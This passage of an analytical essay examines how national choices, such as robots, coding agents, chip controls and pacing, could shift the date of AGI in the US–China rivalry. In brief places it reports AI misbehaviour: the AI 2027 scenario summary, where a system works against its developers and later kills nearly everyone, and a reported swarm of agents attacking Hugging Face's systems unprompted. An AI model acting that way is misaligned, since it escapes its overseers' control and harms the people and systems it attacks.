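Leaders also benefit from followers' progress. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Inkling, a Western model whose developer could lawfully learn from the Chinese model Kimi, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid developers to use GPT and Claude in the same way. Sequoia invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in the rules it criticises. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, Western start-ups that build on them would probably suffer more than the leading American laboratories, which have stronger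 models.

### Illustration: two countries, one date

A simplified example shows why the leader's choice usually matters most. The probabilities are invented. Country A has a 50% chance of building AGI by 2030, country B has a 20% chance, and neither country's success affects the other's. The chance that at least one succeeds is 100% minus the chance that both fail:

*1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6, or 60%*

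Now suppose that one country puts its resources into applications that do little for AGI.

| Case | A's chance | B's chance | Chance of AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither changes course | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| B changes course | 50% | 5% | 52.5% |
| A changes course | 20% | 20% | 36% |

If B changes course, the median date for AGI is still just before the 2030 deadline. If A does, the median moves past it.

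A's choice has more effect partly because A has more to lose, 30 percentage points compared with 15 for B. Each point A loses also lowers the total more, by 0.8 points compared with 0.5 for each point B loses. This is because the success of either one changes the outcome only when the other fails, and B fails 80% of the time while A fails half the time.

Spillovers make the assumption of independence unrealistic. If B could build AGI only by copying A's, the overall chance would be 50% whatever B chose. If A changed course, B would have less to copy. If that cut B's chance from 20% to 10%, the overall chance of AGI by 2030 would be 28% instead of 36%.

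One country's choice could also raise or lower the other's chance. If disappointed researchers and unwanted chips moved from A to B and raised B's chance to 30%, the overall chance would be 44%. If A relied on B's published research, B's change of course might lower A's chance from 50% to 47%. The overall chance would then be about 50%, rather than the 52.5% in the table.

The two countries also face some of the same obstacles. Both will probably fail if AGI needs an idea that nobody has yet had, and both have a better chance if current methods are enough. This overlap makes the true starting figure lower than 60% and B's contribution smaller.

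### Illustration: a one-time cut and slower growth

The length of a delay depends on whether a country moves a fixed share of its compute away from research or slows the growth of research compute. In an example whose numbers are again only illustrative, research compute doubles every seven months and sets the pace of progress.

If a country halves its research compute once and then lets it grow as before, its compute falls to the level of seven months earlier. The country then reaches every later level seven months late, so the delay is the same whether AGI needs ten times today's compute or a million times.

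If a country slows the doubling time from seven months to 14, the delay is longer when a larger increase is still needed. A hundredfold increase takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, doublings. These would take about 46 months at the faster rate and 93 at the slower one, a delay of almost four years. For a tenfold increase, the delay would be about 23 months.

Slower growth of this kind would also halve the growth of AI's time horizon in the model by Whitfill and colleagues. That model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. If it does, the country that slows down also gets less of that speedup, and the gap could widen further.

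Heavy use of applications resembles the one-time cut if users take a steady share of compute, and the slowdown if their share keeps growing. China's daily token use reached about 500 trillion in June 2026, according to Huxiu. That was almost four times the level six months earlier. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also found demand for tokens growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A company that tried to meet all this demand would have less and less compute left for research.

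At Anthropic, by contrast, customers' share of compute fell while sales rose fourteenfold. The company made its models cheaper to run and served less demand than it could have. In September, its Opus 5.5 model reduced the cost of a task by about 40%. A company that has enough chips, or is willing to leave enough demand unmet, can therefore keep the delay from applications close to that from a one-time cut in research compute.

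Losing access to chips is more likely to slow growth. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to lengthen from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to a source cited by The Business Times. The next release, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot might then release two major models in two years instead of four, even if its choice of applications stayed the same.

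### Two national bets from the 1980s

Japan and the United States have each tried to bring machine intelligence forward by choosing applications for it. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the ten-year Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. The ministry wanted computers that could reason with stored knowledge, hold conversations, translate between languages and give expert advice. The targets included a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy.

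The project's researchers, many on loan from Japan's large electronics companies, chose logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules. They planned special machines that would make 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second, when existing computers could make at most about 100,000.

By 1992 the project's researchers had built parallel computers with up to 512 processors and reached the lower end of the speed target. But they hadn't produced machines that could converse or translate as planned, and ordinary commercial computers had become so fast that few companies wanted special ones. *The New York Times* reported that June that the project had cost more than $400 million, as the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

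The US government responded with the Strategic Computing programme, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began in 1983. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put its cost at about $1 billion over ten years. DARPA chose three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, a computer assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. It expected these applications to speed up the work they required on vision, speech, reasoning and chips.

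In 1985 DARPA's vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at walking pace, and by 1987 it could reach about 20 kilometres an hour on a prepared road. Shadows and changes in the light still confused it, and it was far from able to scout a battlefield. DARPA ended the vehicle project soon afterwards, cut its AI research and moved the programme's emphasis towards high-performance computing.

Both governments spent substantial sums, and other countries added their own. Britain, for example, started its £350 million Alvey programme partly in response to Japan. Japan's choice led others to spend more on the same goal, which is evidence against the idea that rivals always offset a country's choice.

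The money seems to have done little to bring forward the methods behind current AI. Large neural networks need a great deal of data and cheap parallel computing, while the Japanese project concentrated on rules and logic. DARPA's programme came closer. It supported parallel computers and helped to fund work on vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers trained a small neural network to steer a van in 1989, though that network wasn't part of the original plan. The chips that made neural networks practical were developed largely for video games. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto used two gaming cards to train the image-recognition system that persuaded much of the field to adopt neural networks.

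Two programmes are too few to show that choosing applications never works, and nobody knows how AI would have developed without them. They also had little money by current standards. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about ten times what Strategic Computing spent in a decade, before adjusting for inflation.

The more important difference is that coding agents already work, whereas the vision technology that DARPA's self-driving vehicle needed didn't exist. DARPA hoped that demand for the vehicle would produce it, but demand alone couldn't. Anthropic sells a tool that its own researchers use every day, so each improvement can help with the next. A country that bets on an application whose basic technology doesn't yet exist is much closer to DARPA's position in 1983.

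## Robots and physical-world data as a route to AGI

DARPA built its self-driving vehicle partly to bring machine vision forward. Several leading Chinese scientists expect more than that from robots. They argue that embodied AI, which senses and acts through a machine, is itself a way to reach AGI. As a case for a national bet, the argument has four steps:

1. General intelligence requires interaction with the physical world, because text only describes that world.
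2. Robots at work produce data about physical interaction that text can't supply.
3. A country with a large manufacturing base can build more robots and has more places to use them, so it can collect more of this data.
4. Such a country could therefore reach AGI by a different road from the American laboratories, even with fewer chips.

China is the obvious candidate to take this route. Stokols's *China's Diverging AI Path* says the country has more than half of the world's industrial robots. But most industrial robots repeat one programmed job and learn nothing from it, so this share is better evidence of China's ability to make and install machines than of its supply of training data.

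The Chinese government also has reasons other than AGI to want robots. *Embodied AI*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025), lists five goals: economic growth, help with an ageing population, a stronger military, influence over countries that buy Chinese robots, and AGI. It traces the AGI goal mainly to scientists and a government research institute. An official who rejected the AGI argument could still fund robots for the other four reasons.

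### How the loop would work

Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, has described a cycle in which a robot acts, learns from the result and acts again. Qian finds parts of the same design in the plans of many Chinese companies and institutes. It has five stages:

1. A multimodal model, which can process images and sound as well as text, interprets the scene and the instruction.
2. A world model predicts how the scene would change after each of several possible actions.
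3. The system chooses the action with the best predicted result, and the robot carries it out.
4. Sensors record what actually happened.
5. Training adjusts the models to make successful actions more likely and predictions more accurate.

Suppose a robot tips a full cup too quickly. Its world model predicted that the water would stay in, but the camera shows a spill. After enough such corrections the robot should handle cups better, and perhaps bowls and buckets too. The system would plan by comparing possible future states of the world, much as LeCun has proposed, rather than by working through steps in language as a reasoning model does.

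Alibaba's Eddie Wu takes the idea further, arguing that AI trained on fixed data can't go far beyond what people have already expressed. He argues that AI with enough feedback from the real world would learn to improve its own training and design until it surpassed human intelligence.

Today's robots complete only part of this loop. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a typical vision-language-action model from the phone maker Xiaomi. One network interprets camera images and an instruction, and another generates the robot's next few movements. The model learned by imitating recorded movements. It doesn't compare predicted futures before it acts or retrain itself on its own successes and failures.

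### Where the Chinese theories differ

The theory's supporters disagree about how much language models contribute:

| Proponent | Role of language models | What a body adds |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu Songchun, Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | Enlarging them can't produce AGI | Learning from little data, guided by built-in values |
| Zhang Bo, Tsinghua University | A necessary foundation | The last of three stages on the way to AGI |
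| Andrew Yao, Turing Award winner | The core of all later advances | An understanding of the physical world |
| Zhang Peng, Zhipu | Part of the robot's "brain" | Feedback that retrains the brain |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | One of several paths | Experience of people and physical surroundings |

Zhu Songchun disagrees most strongly with the American approach. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that he compared work on large language models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. He wants AI that learns many tasks from little data, as a child does, and that has values which motivate it to explore.

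In Zhang Bo's account, AI interacts first with people through language models, then with virtual worlds as a software agent, and finally with the physical world through a robot. Yao treats robots as the next step after language models but expects large models to remain the foundation.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is separate from Zhu's institute, has no single position on the route to AGI. Its founder, Huang Tiejun, names three paths: large models trained on data, embodied models and imitation of the brain. He expects AGI to combine them. The academy itself predicted that world models would become the main path in 2026.

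These differences affect which country the theory favours. If Zhu is right, America's lead in language models matters little, but if Yao is right, the best robots will need the best large models, which American companies have. Not all Chinese companies accept the theory. Qian reports that DeepSeek, which is openly trying to build AGI, has shown no clear interest in robots.

### The Georgetown studies of Wuhan and embodied AI

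CSET has published two studies of the embodied route. The first, *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, May 2025), uses Chinese government notices, institutes' websites and news reports to describe two projects in Wuhan. In one, which began in 2021, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Huawei are putting AI into local industry. In the other, a Peking University institute whose chief scientist is Zhu is building a "large-scale social simulator".

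The simulator is a virtual society of millions of people. Its developers released version 1.0 in 2024 and want to use it to predict the effects of social policies and to help govern large cities. Hannas and his co-authors conclude that Wuhan is a test for a national programme, in which AI would become more general by taking part in everyday human activity.

The evidence for that conclusion comes largely from the developers' own descriptions. The study cites no test in which an AI became more general after learning in the simulator. A simulated city is also a poor example of physical experience, because the AI still learns from someone's description of the world, in this case the programmers' model of people.

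The second study, *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, December 2025), covers the whole country and draws on official announcements, scientists' statements and academic papers. It found that Beijing's city government had named embodied intelligence as a new path to general AI in May 2023. A Chinese guide from 2024 grades embodied systems by level of development, with AGI as the final grade. The study concludes that influential Chinese scientists and policymakers see no conflict between practical applications and AGI.

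To count the papers, the researchers searched titles and abstracts from January 2022 to September 2025 for terms such as "embodied AI" and kept those with at least one author at a Chinese institution. The number of papers rose from 2023 and peaked in spring 2025. Tsinghua University published the most, 43, or about one a month. The researchers didn't count papers from other countries, so their results can't show that China does more of this work than the United States. Some of the rise may also have come from scientists applying fashionable terms to existing robotics research.

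The statements in the study show that the theory has eminent supporters, but because they are a selection, they can't show how many Chinese AI scientists agree. Hannas and colleagues read the ambiguous Chinese term for general AI as AGI, while CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu*, a translated interview with Zhu, renders it as "general purpose AI". Some of the documents may therefore describe less ambitious goals than the English suggests.

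The study's researchers can't tell how much of the work will speed up AGI and how much will simply produce better robots, and they accept that embodiment "will not lead automatically to AGI".

### What robots learn from more data

Evidence for the second step of the argument has improved quickly. Xiaomi recorded more than 100,000 hours of people doing tasks with handheld grippers, which resemble a robot's hand. To measure the effect of adding data, it trained versions of its model on different amounts of these recordings, up to 20,000 hours. It then gave every version the same further training on robots and tested them on four household tasks, such as tidying shoes, in rooms the robot hadn't seen.

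| Hours of gripper recordings | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

Each doubling of the hours raised the success rate, but by less as the total grew. If every further doubling added six percentage points, as the last one did, the success rate would reach 95% at about 200,000 hours. Reaching 95% would take more hours if the gains keep shrinking.

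Other groups have found similar improvements. *EgoScale* (2026) increased first-person human data from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, and robots' average task completion rose from 0.30 to 0.71. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports steady gains as data from real robots increased from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

Robots are much less capable when the task itself is new. Xiaomi's model had already trained on the four household tasks in other rooms. In a simulated kitchen, it completed 32% of multi-step tasks that it hadn't trained on, compared with 15% for the best earlier model in the comparison. On another simulated test, it completed fewer than 4% of tasks with open-ended instructions.

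*GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published by the American company Generalist in August 2026, reports the most striking result on new tasks. After seeing a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, a robot succeeded 59% of the time across ten tasks, such as opening a jar, without further training. With five minutes of examples and a very small amount of training, success rose to 83%. The tasks were short and simple, but robots normally need far more training for each new job.

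More varied data may not make robots precise. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats coping with new situations and making exact movements as largely separate abilities, so a robot could recognise every kind of plug and still fail to push one into a socket. Researchers also can't yet predict progress in robotics as well as they can for language models, which *RoboJEPA* (2026) attributes to a shortage of good interaction data.

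Robot models are still small, which leaves room for rapid growth. Yicai's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026) reports that most have about seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, whereas language models reached hundreds of billions years ago. The five-year estimate in the title comes from Zhang Jianzhong, whose company sells AI chips and would benefit if robot developers wanted more computing power.

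### Most of the data comes from people

The third step assumes that a country needs many working robots to collect physical data. So far, the largest collections have come mainly from people. Xiaomi chose handheld grippers because controlling robots remotely is slow and expensive, and such recordings tend to cover few tasks and places. The Chinese start-up Spirit AI has hired about 1,000 people to record everyday and industrial work, according to Arab News' *China’s robot makers have mastered the moves*, which draws on Reuters interviews. Any country can hire people and give them grippers. Generalist had gathered half a million hours of real-world data, five times Xiaomi's 100,000, by the time it released its previous model, GEN-1.

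Robots could become the larger source if companies put enough of them to work. The Czech news report *Čína chce ovládnout embodied AI a mění roboty v novou výrobní sílu* (Centrum.cz) describes a Chinese programme to create the capacity to deploy 10,000 humanoid robots by the end of 2026. If that many robots each worked eight hours a day, they would produce 80,000 hours of data daily and match Xiaomi's collection in little more than a day. At that rate, they would take about three and a half years to reach 100 million hours, which Gasgoo's *Embodied AI Faces More Than Just a Data Shortage* (2026) describes as a popular target.

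However, many of those hours would be repetitive. If a robot lifts the same crate all day, the data it records after the first morning does little to improve a model. Chinese companies also use different sensors and data formats, so they can't easily combine what their robots record. China's large manufacturing base would help most if many robots did varied work and their developers shared the data, but neither is common yet.

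### Progress without bodies

The first step of the argument, that general intelligence needs physical interaction, has the weakest support. AI without a body has already gone further in mathematics and coding than a strict version of the theory implies, even allowing for how easy work in those fields is to check.

Robots depend on language models. Xiaomi built its robot model on an Alibaba model that already understood images and text. In March 2025, UBTech's humanoids worked in a car factory with a model based on DeepSeek's R1. In October 2026, Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, one of China's most successful robot makers, said that tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 on robots had been encouraging and that GPT-7 could bring robotics its "ChatGPT moment". His view that a breakthrough could come from an American model fits Yao's version of the theory much better than Zhu's.

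There is less evidence for the reverse, that training on physical data improves a model's general reasoning. Xiaomi and Generalist tested whether physical data made their models better at handling objects, not whether it improved their legal reasoning or scientific judgement. Xiaomi even had to mix ordinary images and text into the training to preserve its model's existing abilities. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with robot data and one without, and compare them on work that involves no robot. Until someone does this, supporters can still argue that a body provides common sense that current tests miss, but with little evidence.

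### Slow learning and unreliable robots

Robots learn more slowly than coding agents, which can attempt a problem thousands of times in parallel. A robot practicing in the physical world has to act in real time, and if it drops a jar, it has to wait for someone to clean up. Simulation speeds up training. The Chinese company DexForce says it can prepare a robot for some industrial tasks in six to eight hours using simulation. But simulators reproduce contact between objects imperfectly, so developers still have to test what the robot has learned on real equipment.

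Robots may need fewer attempts to learn a task than they used to. Engineers at the Chinese company JoyIn watched a robot repeatedly fail to put headphones into a cupboard above its reach. After they showed it videos of people managing the task, the robot pushed a box towards the cupboard and tried to step onto the box. This is a single anecdote from the developer, but it is consistent with Generalist's finding that a well-trained model can learn from one example.

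The loop also depends on customers continuing to use the robots. Chi (2026) reports in *China's embodied intelligence is moving from stage to factory floor*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper, that eight robots inspecting tablet computers in Nanchang reach 80–90% of human efficiency. Battery maker CATL says Spirit AI's robots connect flexible wires with more than 99% success. These robots do real work, but each does a narrow job in a controlled place. Robots that can only do narrow jobs collect narrow data, so they lack the better data that would let them do more.

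Robotics consultant Georg Stieler thinks optimists may be right about when a model will first handle many unfamiliar tasks in demonstrations. He would add "years, not months" to that date before customers can rely on it.

### A theory that suits a country short of chips

The chip shortage gives Chinese laboratories a motive to favour this theory, but some of its supporters held it long before the shortage began. Zhang Bo pioneered embodied AI research in China in the 1980s, and Zhu's institute was founded in 2020, two years before the American export controls. The motive explains the theory's recent popularity better than its origin, and it is not evidence for or against the theory.

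The more serious problem is that robots don't remove the need for chips. Zhu Mingxuan, who leads development of JoyIn's robot AI, expects the chip shortage to become serious as robots grow more capable. Zhang Jianzhong thinks the next major advances will need thousands or tens of thousands of processors. China might manage that, since the largest American clusters contain far more. But American robot companies can buy chips more easily and already lead in some of the most advanced robot models. *China's robot firms' lament* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese robot companies lack both enough data and a good "brain". Their manufacturing lead gives them cheap robot bodies and willing customers, but this only partly makes up for these weaknesses.

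### With and without physical work

Robots affect the date of AGI most clearly when the definition includes physical work. AGI then arrives only when both the thinking and the physical abilities are ready, so the slower of the two sets the date. In a made-up example, AI can do all cognitive work in 2029 and robots can do all physical work in 2034:

| Change | AGI without physical work | AGI with physical work |
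|---|---|---|
| None | 2029 | 2034 |
| Robots arrive three years sooner | 2029 | 2031 |
| Cognitive AI arrives two years sooner | 2027 | 2034 |

Under the broader definition, a successful national bet on robots brings AGI forward by three years, while a bet on coding agents doesn't bring it forward at all. The results are reversed under the narrower definition. However, AI that could do the work of the best researchers would probably speed up robotics too, so earlier cognitive AI might also bring the 2034 date forward.

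Requiring both abilities also makes the median forecast later. If each has a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 and the two are independent, the chance that both arrive by then is 25%. This affects the Metaculus forecast, which also requires robotic skill.

If Zhang Bo is right that full general intelligence needs a body, robots matter under both definitions. In that case, investing in robots could bring AGI forward, provided that it produced varied data and somebody used the data to train a more general model. Wang Yequan of the Beijing Academy and his co-author Sun Aixin describe embodied AI as either an essential path to AGI or part of what AGI means. Experiments could test whether it is an essential path, but including it in the definition only changes what people agree to call AGI.

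None of the proponents in the table gives a year for AGI in the statements that Qian and CSET collected. The nearest estimates concern robots. *'ChatGPT Moment' for Physical AI Is About Five Years Away, Expert Says* (Ge, 2026) reports that Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua, said in June 2026 that a ChatGPT-style breakthrough in physical AI was about five years away. Wang Xingxing thinks it could come with GPT-7, possibly in 2027. His test is whether robots can follow spoken instructions to complete 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places. Experts at a Beijing robot conference in August expected large-scale use in three to eight years, depending on the job.

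Qian expects the physical loop to take far longer to close than the software loop that American executives describe. The theory's supporters mostly present robots as necessary for reaching AGI, and seldom as a way to reach it faster.

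## How published forecasts treat national choices

Some forecasters leave national choices out, others mention one as a condition, and a few write scenarios in which governments choose differently. The choices they include are nearly always about how fast to develop AI or who may have the chips. Forecasters who publish dates seldom ask what would happen if a country chose to focus on robots, and there are few dated forecasts from people who see robots as a route to AGI.

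### Forecasts with no countries in them

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues cover surveys, prediction markets, compute models and scenarios, but leave out comparisons of national strategies. They trace disagreement about AGI to three questions: whether current methods can produce it, how fast AI will spread, and how suddenly its abilities will grow. A country's choice of AI applications could affect the answers to all three, even though the review doesn't cover it.

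In its surveys of researchers, AI Impacts also doesn't ask respondents to assume anything about what the United States or China builds. A researcher who thinks this matters has to guess what each country will do and give a single date based on that guess. If one respondent expected both countries to concentrate on coding agents, another expected them to concentrate on robots, and both answered 2042, readers couldn't tell that their assumptions differed. The Metaculus question has the same limitation.

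Compute models include quantities that a government could influence. Cotra's model, for example, had a ceiling on spending, and a government could push real spending above or below it. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections. A reader could lower the projected research compute to represent a company that gives more of its chips to customers, but would have to work out separately how a national strategy might cause that.

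Epoch AI's GATE, a 2025 model of automation and economic growth, comes closer to connecting AI applications with AGI arrival dates. In GATE, automation makes the economy larger, which allows more investment in chips and then further automation. But the share of work that AI can automate depends on effective compute, and the model has only one economy, so it can't represent one country using AI in factories while another uses it for AI research.

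### "No substantial deliberate slowdown"

Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027, provided there was no deliberate slowdown. This condition concerns only the pace of development, not the choice of applications. If the leading American companies all moved their chips from coding agents to factory software, and this delayed the superhuman AI researcher by years, the condition would still be met and the forecast would be wrong.

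The forecasters implicitly treat a national shift away from coding agents as unlikely. This is reasonable over a short period, since companies order much of their computing power more than a year ahead and have a strong commercial reason to keep selling coding agents. It would be a much larger assumption in a forecast for 2040, because a country could have rebuilt its AI industry around something else by then.

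Lifland and colleagues also think that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model. A country that had focused on robots could then obtain the system soon after a country that had focused on coding agents built it.

### What changes in the scenarios

Scenario writers can change a government's choices and trace the results. The AI Futures Project has published two such works, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026). Anthropic's *2028* (2026) compares two futures for American and Chinese AI. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote a set of scenarios called *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, examines what would follow if one country pulled far ahead.

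| Scenario | National choice | Concerns | What the choice mainly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Whether the United States slows its leading project | Pace | The consequences, and the date by a few months |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Whether governments agree to limit frontier AI | Pace | The date |
| Anthropic | Whether the United States tightens controls on chips and copying | Chips | The size of the American lead, and the consequences |
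| CFG | Whether governments race or sign a treaty | Pace | The consequences, and the date if there is a treaty |
| CNAS | How a country responds to a rival's AGI | Response to a rival | The leader and the consequences |

In none of them is the main choice about applications, although applications appear in the background of several.

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. In mid-2026 China's leaders, who had held back, begin to nationalise the country's AI research and direct most new chips to one large site. China stays about six months behind and steals one of OpenBrain's models in early 2027. That autumn OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system is working against them, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to keep using it.

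In this scenario, the committee's decision has little effect on when superintelligence arrives but a large effect on what happens afterwards. If the committee continues development, superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027 and AI later kills nearly everyone. If it slows development, superintelligence arrives a few months later and a small group of people keeps control of it.

In the scenario, the United States bets on automated research and China bets on a single national project. Both bets are the same in the two endings, so comparing the endings doesn't show the effect of either. That would require a third version, in which OpenBrain spent 2026 on office assistants or robots. The Chinese bet also hasn't happened as written. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), an Italian news report on the CNAS study, Stokes warns against describing China as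 already in a centralised, declared race to AGI.

Six writers published *Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation, calling it the least bad plan they know of. In November the group cited it when calling for an international agreement to follow an industry-wide pause. Unlike the other scenarios, it is meant to change when AGI arrives. The group's own forecast is far earlier than the year in the title.

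### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028 in both of its scenarios. In the first, American policymakers stop chip smuggling, cut off Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad, act against distillation and encourage AI adoption. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and China doesn't match the abilities of the best 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. In the second, policymakers do none of this, and Chinese models are a few months behind.

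American policy therefore affects when China gets the technology, but not when it first arrives. In the second scenario, China's AI Plus policy spreads slightly weaker models through the economy and the armed forces so quickly that China gains more from them than the United States does from its better ones. This choice of applications changes the balance of power but not the arrival date.

The lower end of the 12–24 month range is easier to defend than the upper end. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If effective compute grows about 11-fold a year, as trends in the Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues imply, that advantage equals a lead of about 12 months. A 24-month lead would require an advantage of more than 120-fold, so better American algorithms would have to supply the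 rest. Anthropic argues that they would, because a company with more chips can run more experiments. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, since they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

### Scenarios that start from AGI or from rivalry

CFG's team listed 25 factors that might shape the future of AI and kept nine, each either true or false in a given scenario, which gives 512 possible combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios.

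Three of the nine factors concern countries:

- The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- Both governments have started projects worth more than $10 billion to outpace each other.
- At least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, China and the EU, have signed a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models.

The factor closest to application focus was "quick AI uptake", defined as more than a billion weekly users. CFG dropped it because uptake depends heavily on how capable AI is and how much developers compete. That is a sensible way to keep the list short, but it also leaves out any effect of uptake on capability or competition, such as customers paying for the next round of research.

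CFG also ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, because it thought governments would probably not treat AI as a security priority until AI could speed up its own development. Japan and the United States started large rival AI programmes in the 1980s, before AI could do this, but they are only a partial counterexample because they were much smaller than the race CFG has in mind. CFG's rule means its scenarios can't include a long government race that fails to produce automated research.

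Stokes assumes that AGI arrives and doesn't forecast when. He argues that the first country to have it won't automatically dominate the others, because it still has to turn the technology into economic growth, political influence and military strength. He focuses mostly on the possibility that China gets there first, perhaps by a different technical route that includes robots and world models.

Progress that comes from robots in factories could affect how much warning other countries get. Stokes argues that AI programmes are harder to monitor than nuclear ones because chips, data centres and skilled staff all have ordinary civilian uses. American analysts watching for a huge cluster of chips might miss progress made in factories. He examines possible American responses ranging from diplomacy and faster American development to cyber operations and military options. A government that had misjudged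 the Chinese programme could choose a dangerous response for no reason.

Mathematical models of the race to AGI also leave out applications. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the United States and China as two players who either cooperate or sabotage each other. Neither can choose to build something other than AGI. In the simplest version, a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes cooperation harder. When Root adds risks that threaten both countries, such as losing control of AI, cooperation becomes possible.

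### Slowing by no more than the lead

Anthropic's chief executive gives the best-known argument for connecting national rivalry with the date AGI arrives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies should slow the improvement of AI so that safety work can keep up, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because, in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

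He wants democracies to slow down by no more than their lead, because otherwise Chinese developers who hadn't slowed down would pass them. He therefore wants to make that lead as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking machines, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation.

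Suppose American companies are seven months ahead and decide to work at half speed, while Chinese companies continue as before. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 14 months. By then, American progress is seven months behind where it would have been at full speed.

Seven months is also the longest the United States could delay AGI on its own in this example, because if American companies stopped work altogether, China would still build it seven months after they would have. That is well short of Amodei's year or two, but a lead of 12 to 24 months, as in Anthropic's more hopeful scenario, would allow a delay that long. Chip controls could therefore delay AGI indirectly by giving American companies more room to slow down, but only if the companies then did so.

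President Trump has rejected a slowdown. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On that view, a larger lead is worth having for its own sake, and chip controls would not delay AGI.

### Whether China would keep going at the same speed

The calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that it does, and compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. The developers distill American models, wait for training data to get cheaper, and copy methods that others have already tested.

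The Institute for Progress estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones. By past trends, that should put the American developers about 13 months ahead. Distillation, which here means training Chinese models on the outputs of American ones, reduces that lead by about half. Building on the Institute's estimate, ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese models are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers couldn't follow American work.

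If this is right, slowing AI development in the United States would also slow it in China, and American companies could delay AGI by more than their present lead without losing that lead. According to ChinaTalk, limits on compute, or on using AI to automate research, would use up much of the lead but probably not all of it. If companies only waited longer to release finished models, the gap might stay the same or widen, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. But later releases wouldn't delay the creation of AGI.

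The estimate for distillation relies on scarce evidence, including experiments that DeepSeek published in 2025. It may also be going out of date, because Anthropic reports early signs that its defences have cut the data available to distillers by 90–99%, though it expects people to find ways around them. If Chinese developers can copy less, the American lead will grow, but an American slowdown will also do less to hold them back, which is a drawback for supporters of pacing.

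Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, puts less weight on a lead measured in months. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Because research is hard to divide among more machines, this might make the American company's research only about 1.9 times as fast. The American company could still slow down to the Chinese company's speed, using less than a third of its own chips, and speed up again if necessary. He considers several ways this could fail, for example if the Chinese government pooled its companies' chips and the American companies couldn't do the same.

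Parrack also suggests that pacing might not delay AI at all. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months in 2026, and more careful work might have prevented them. This is plausible for a mild slowdown, but one long enough to provide Amodei's extra year or two must delay AI.

### When pacing is a choice of application

Parrack defines pacing as running AI research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the compute that companies spend on it, while they continue to deploy AI. Hospitals, factories or the armed forces could then use the freed chips. A government that imposed such a cap would be moving compute from research to applications, even if it described the policy only as a safety measure.

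A limit on AI that does AI research would be even more selective, because it would restrict only that use. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi discusses a December 2026 follow-up in which Amodei sets out five elements for legislation, including a speed limit on full recursive self-improvement.

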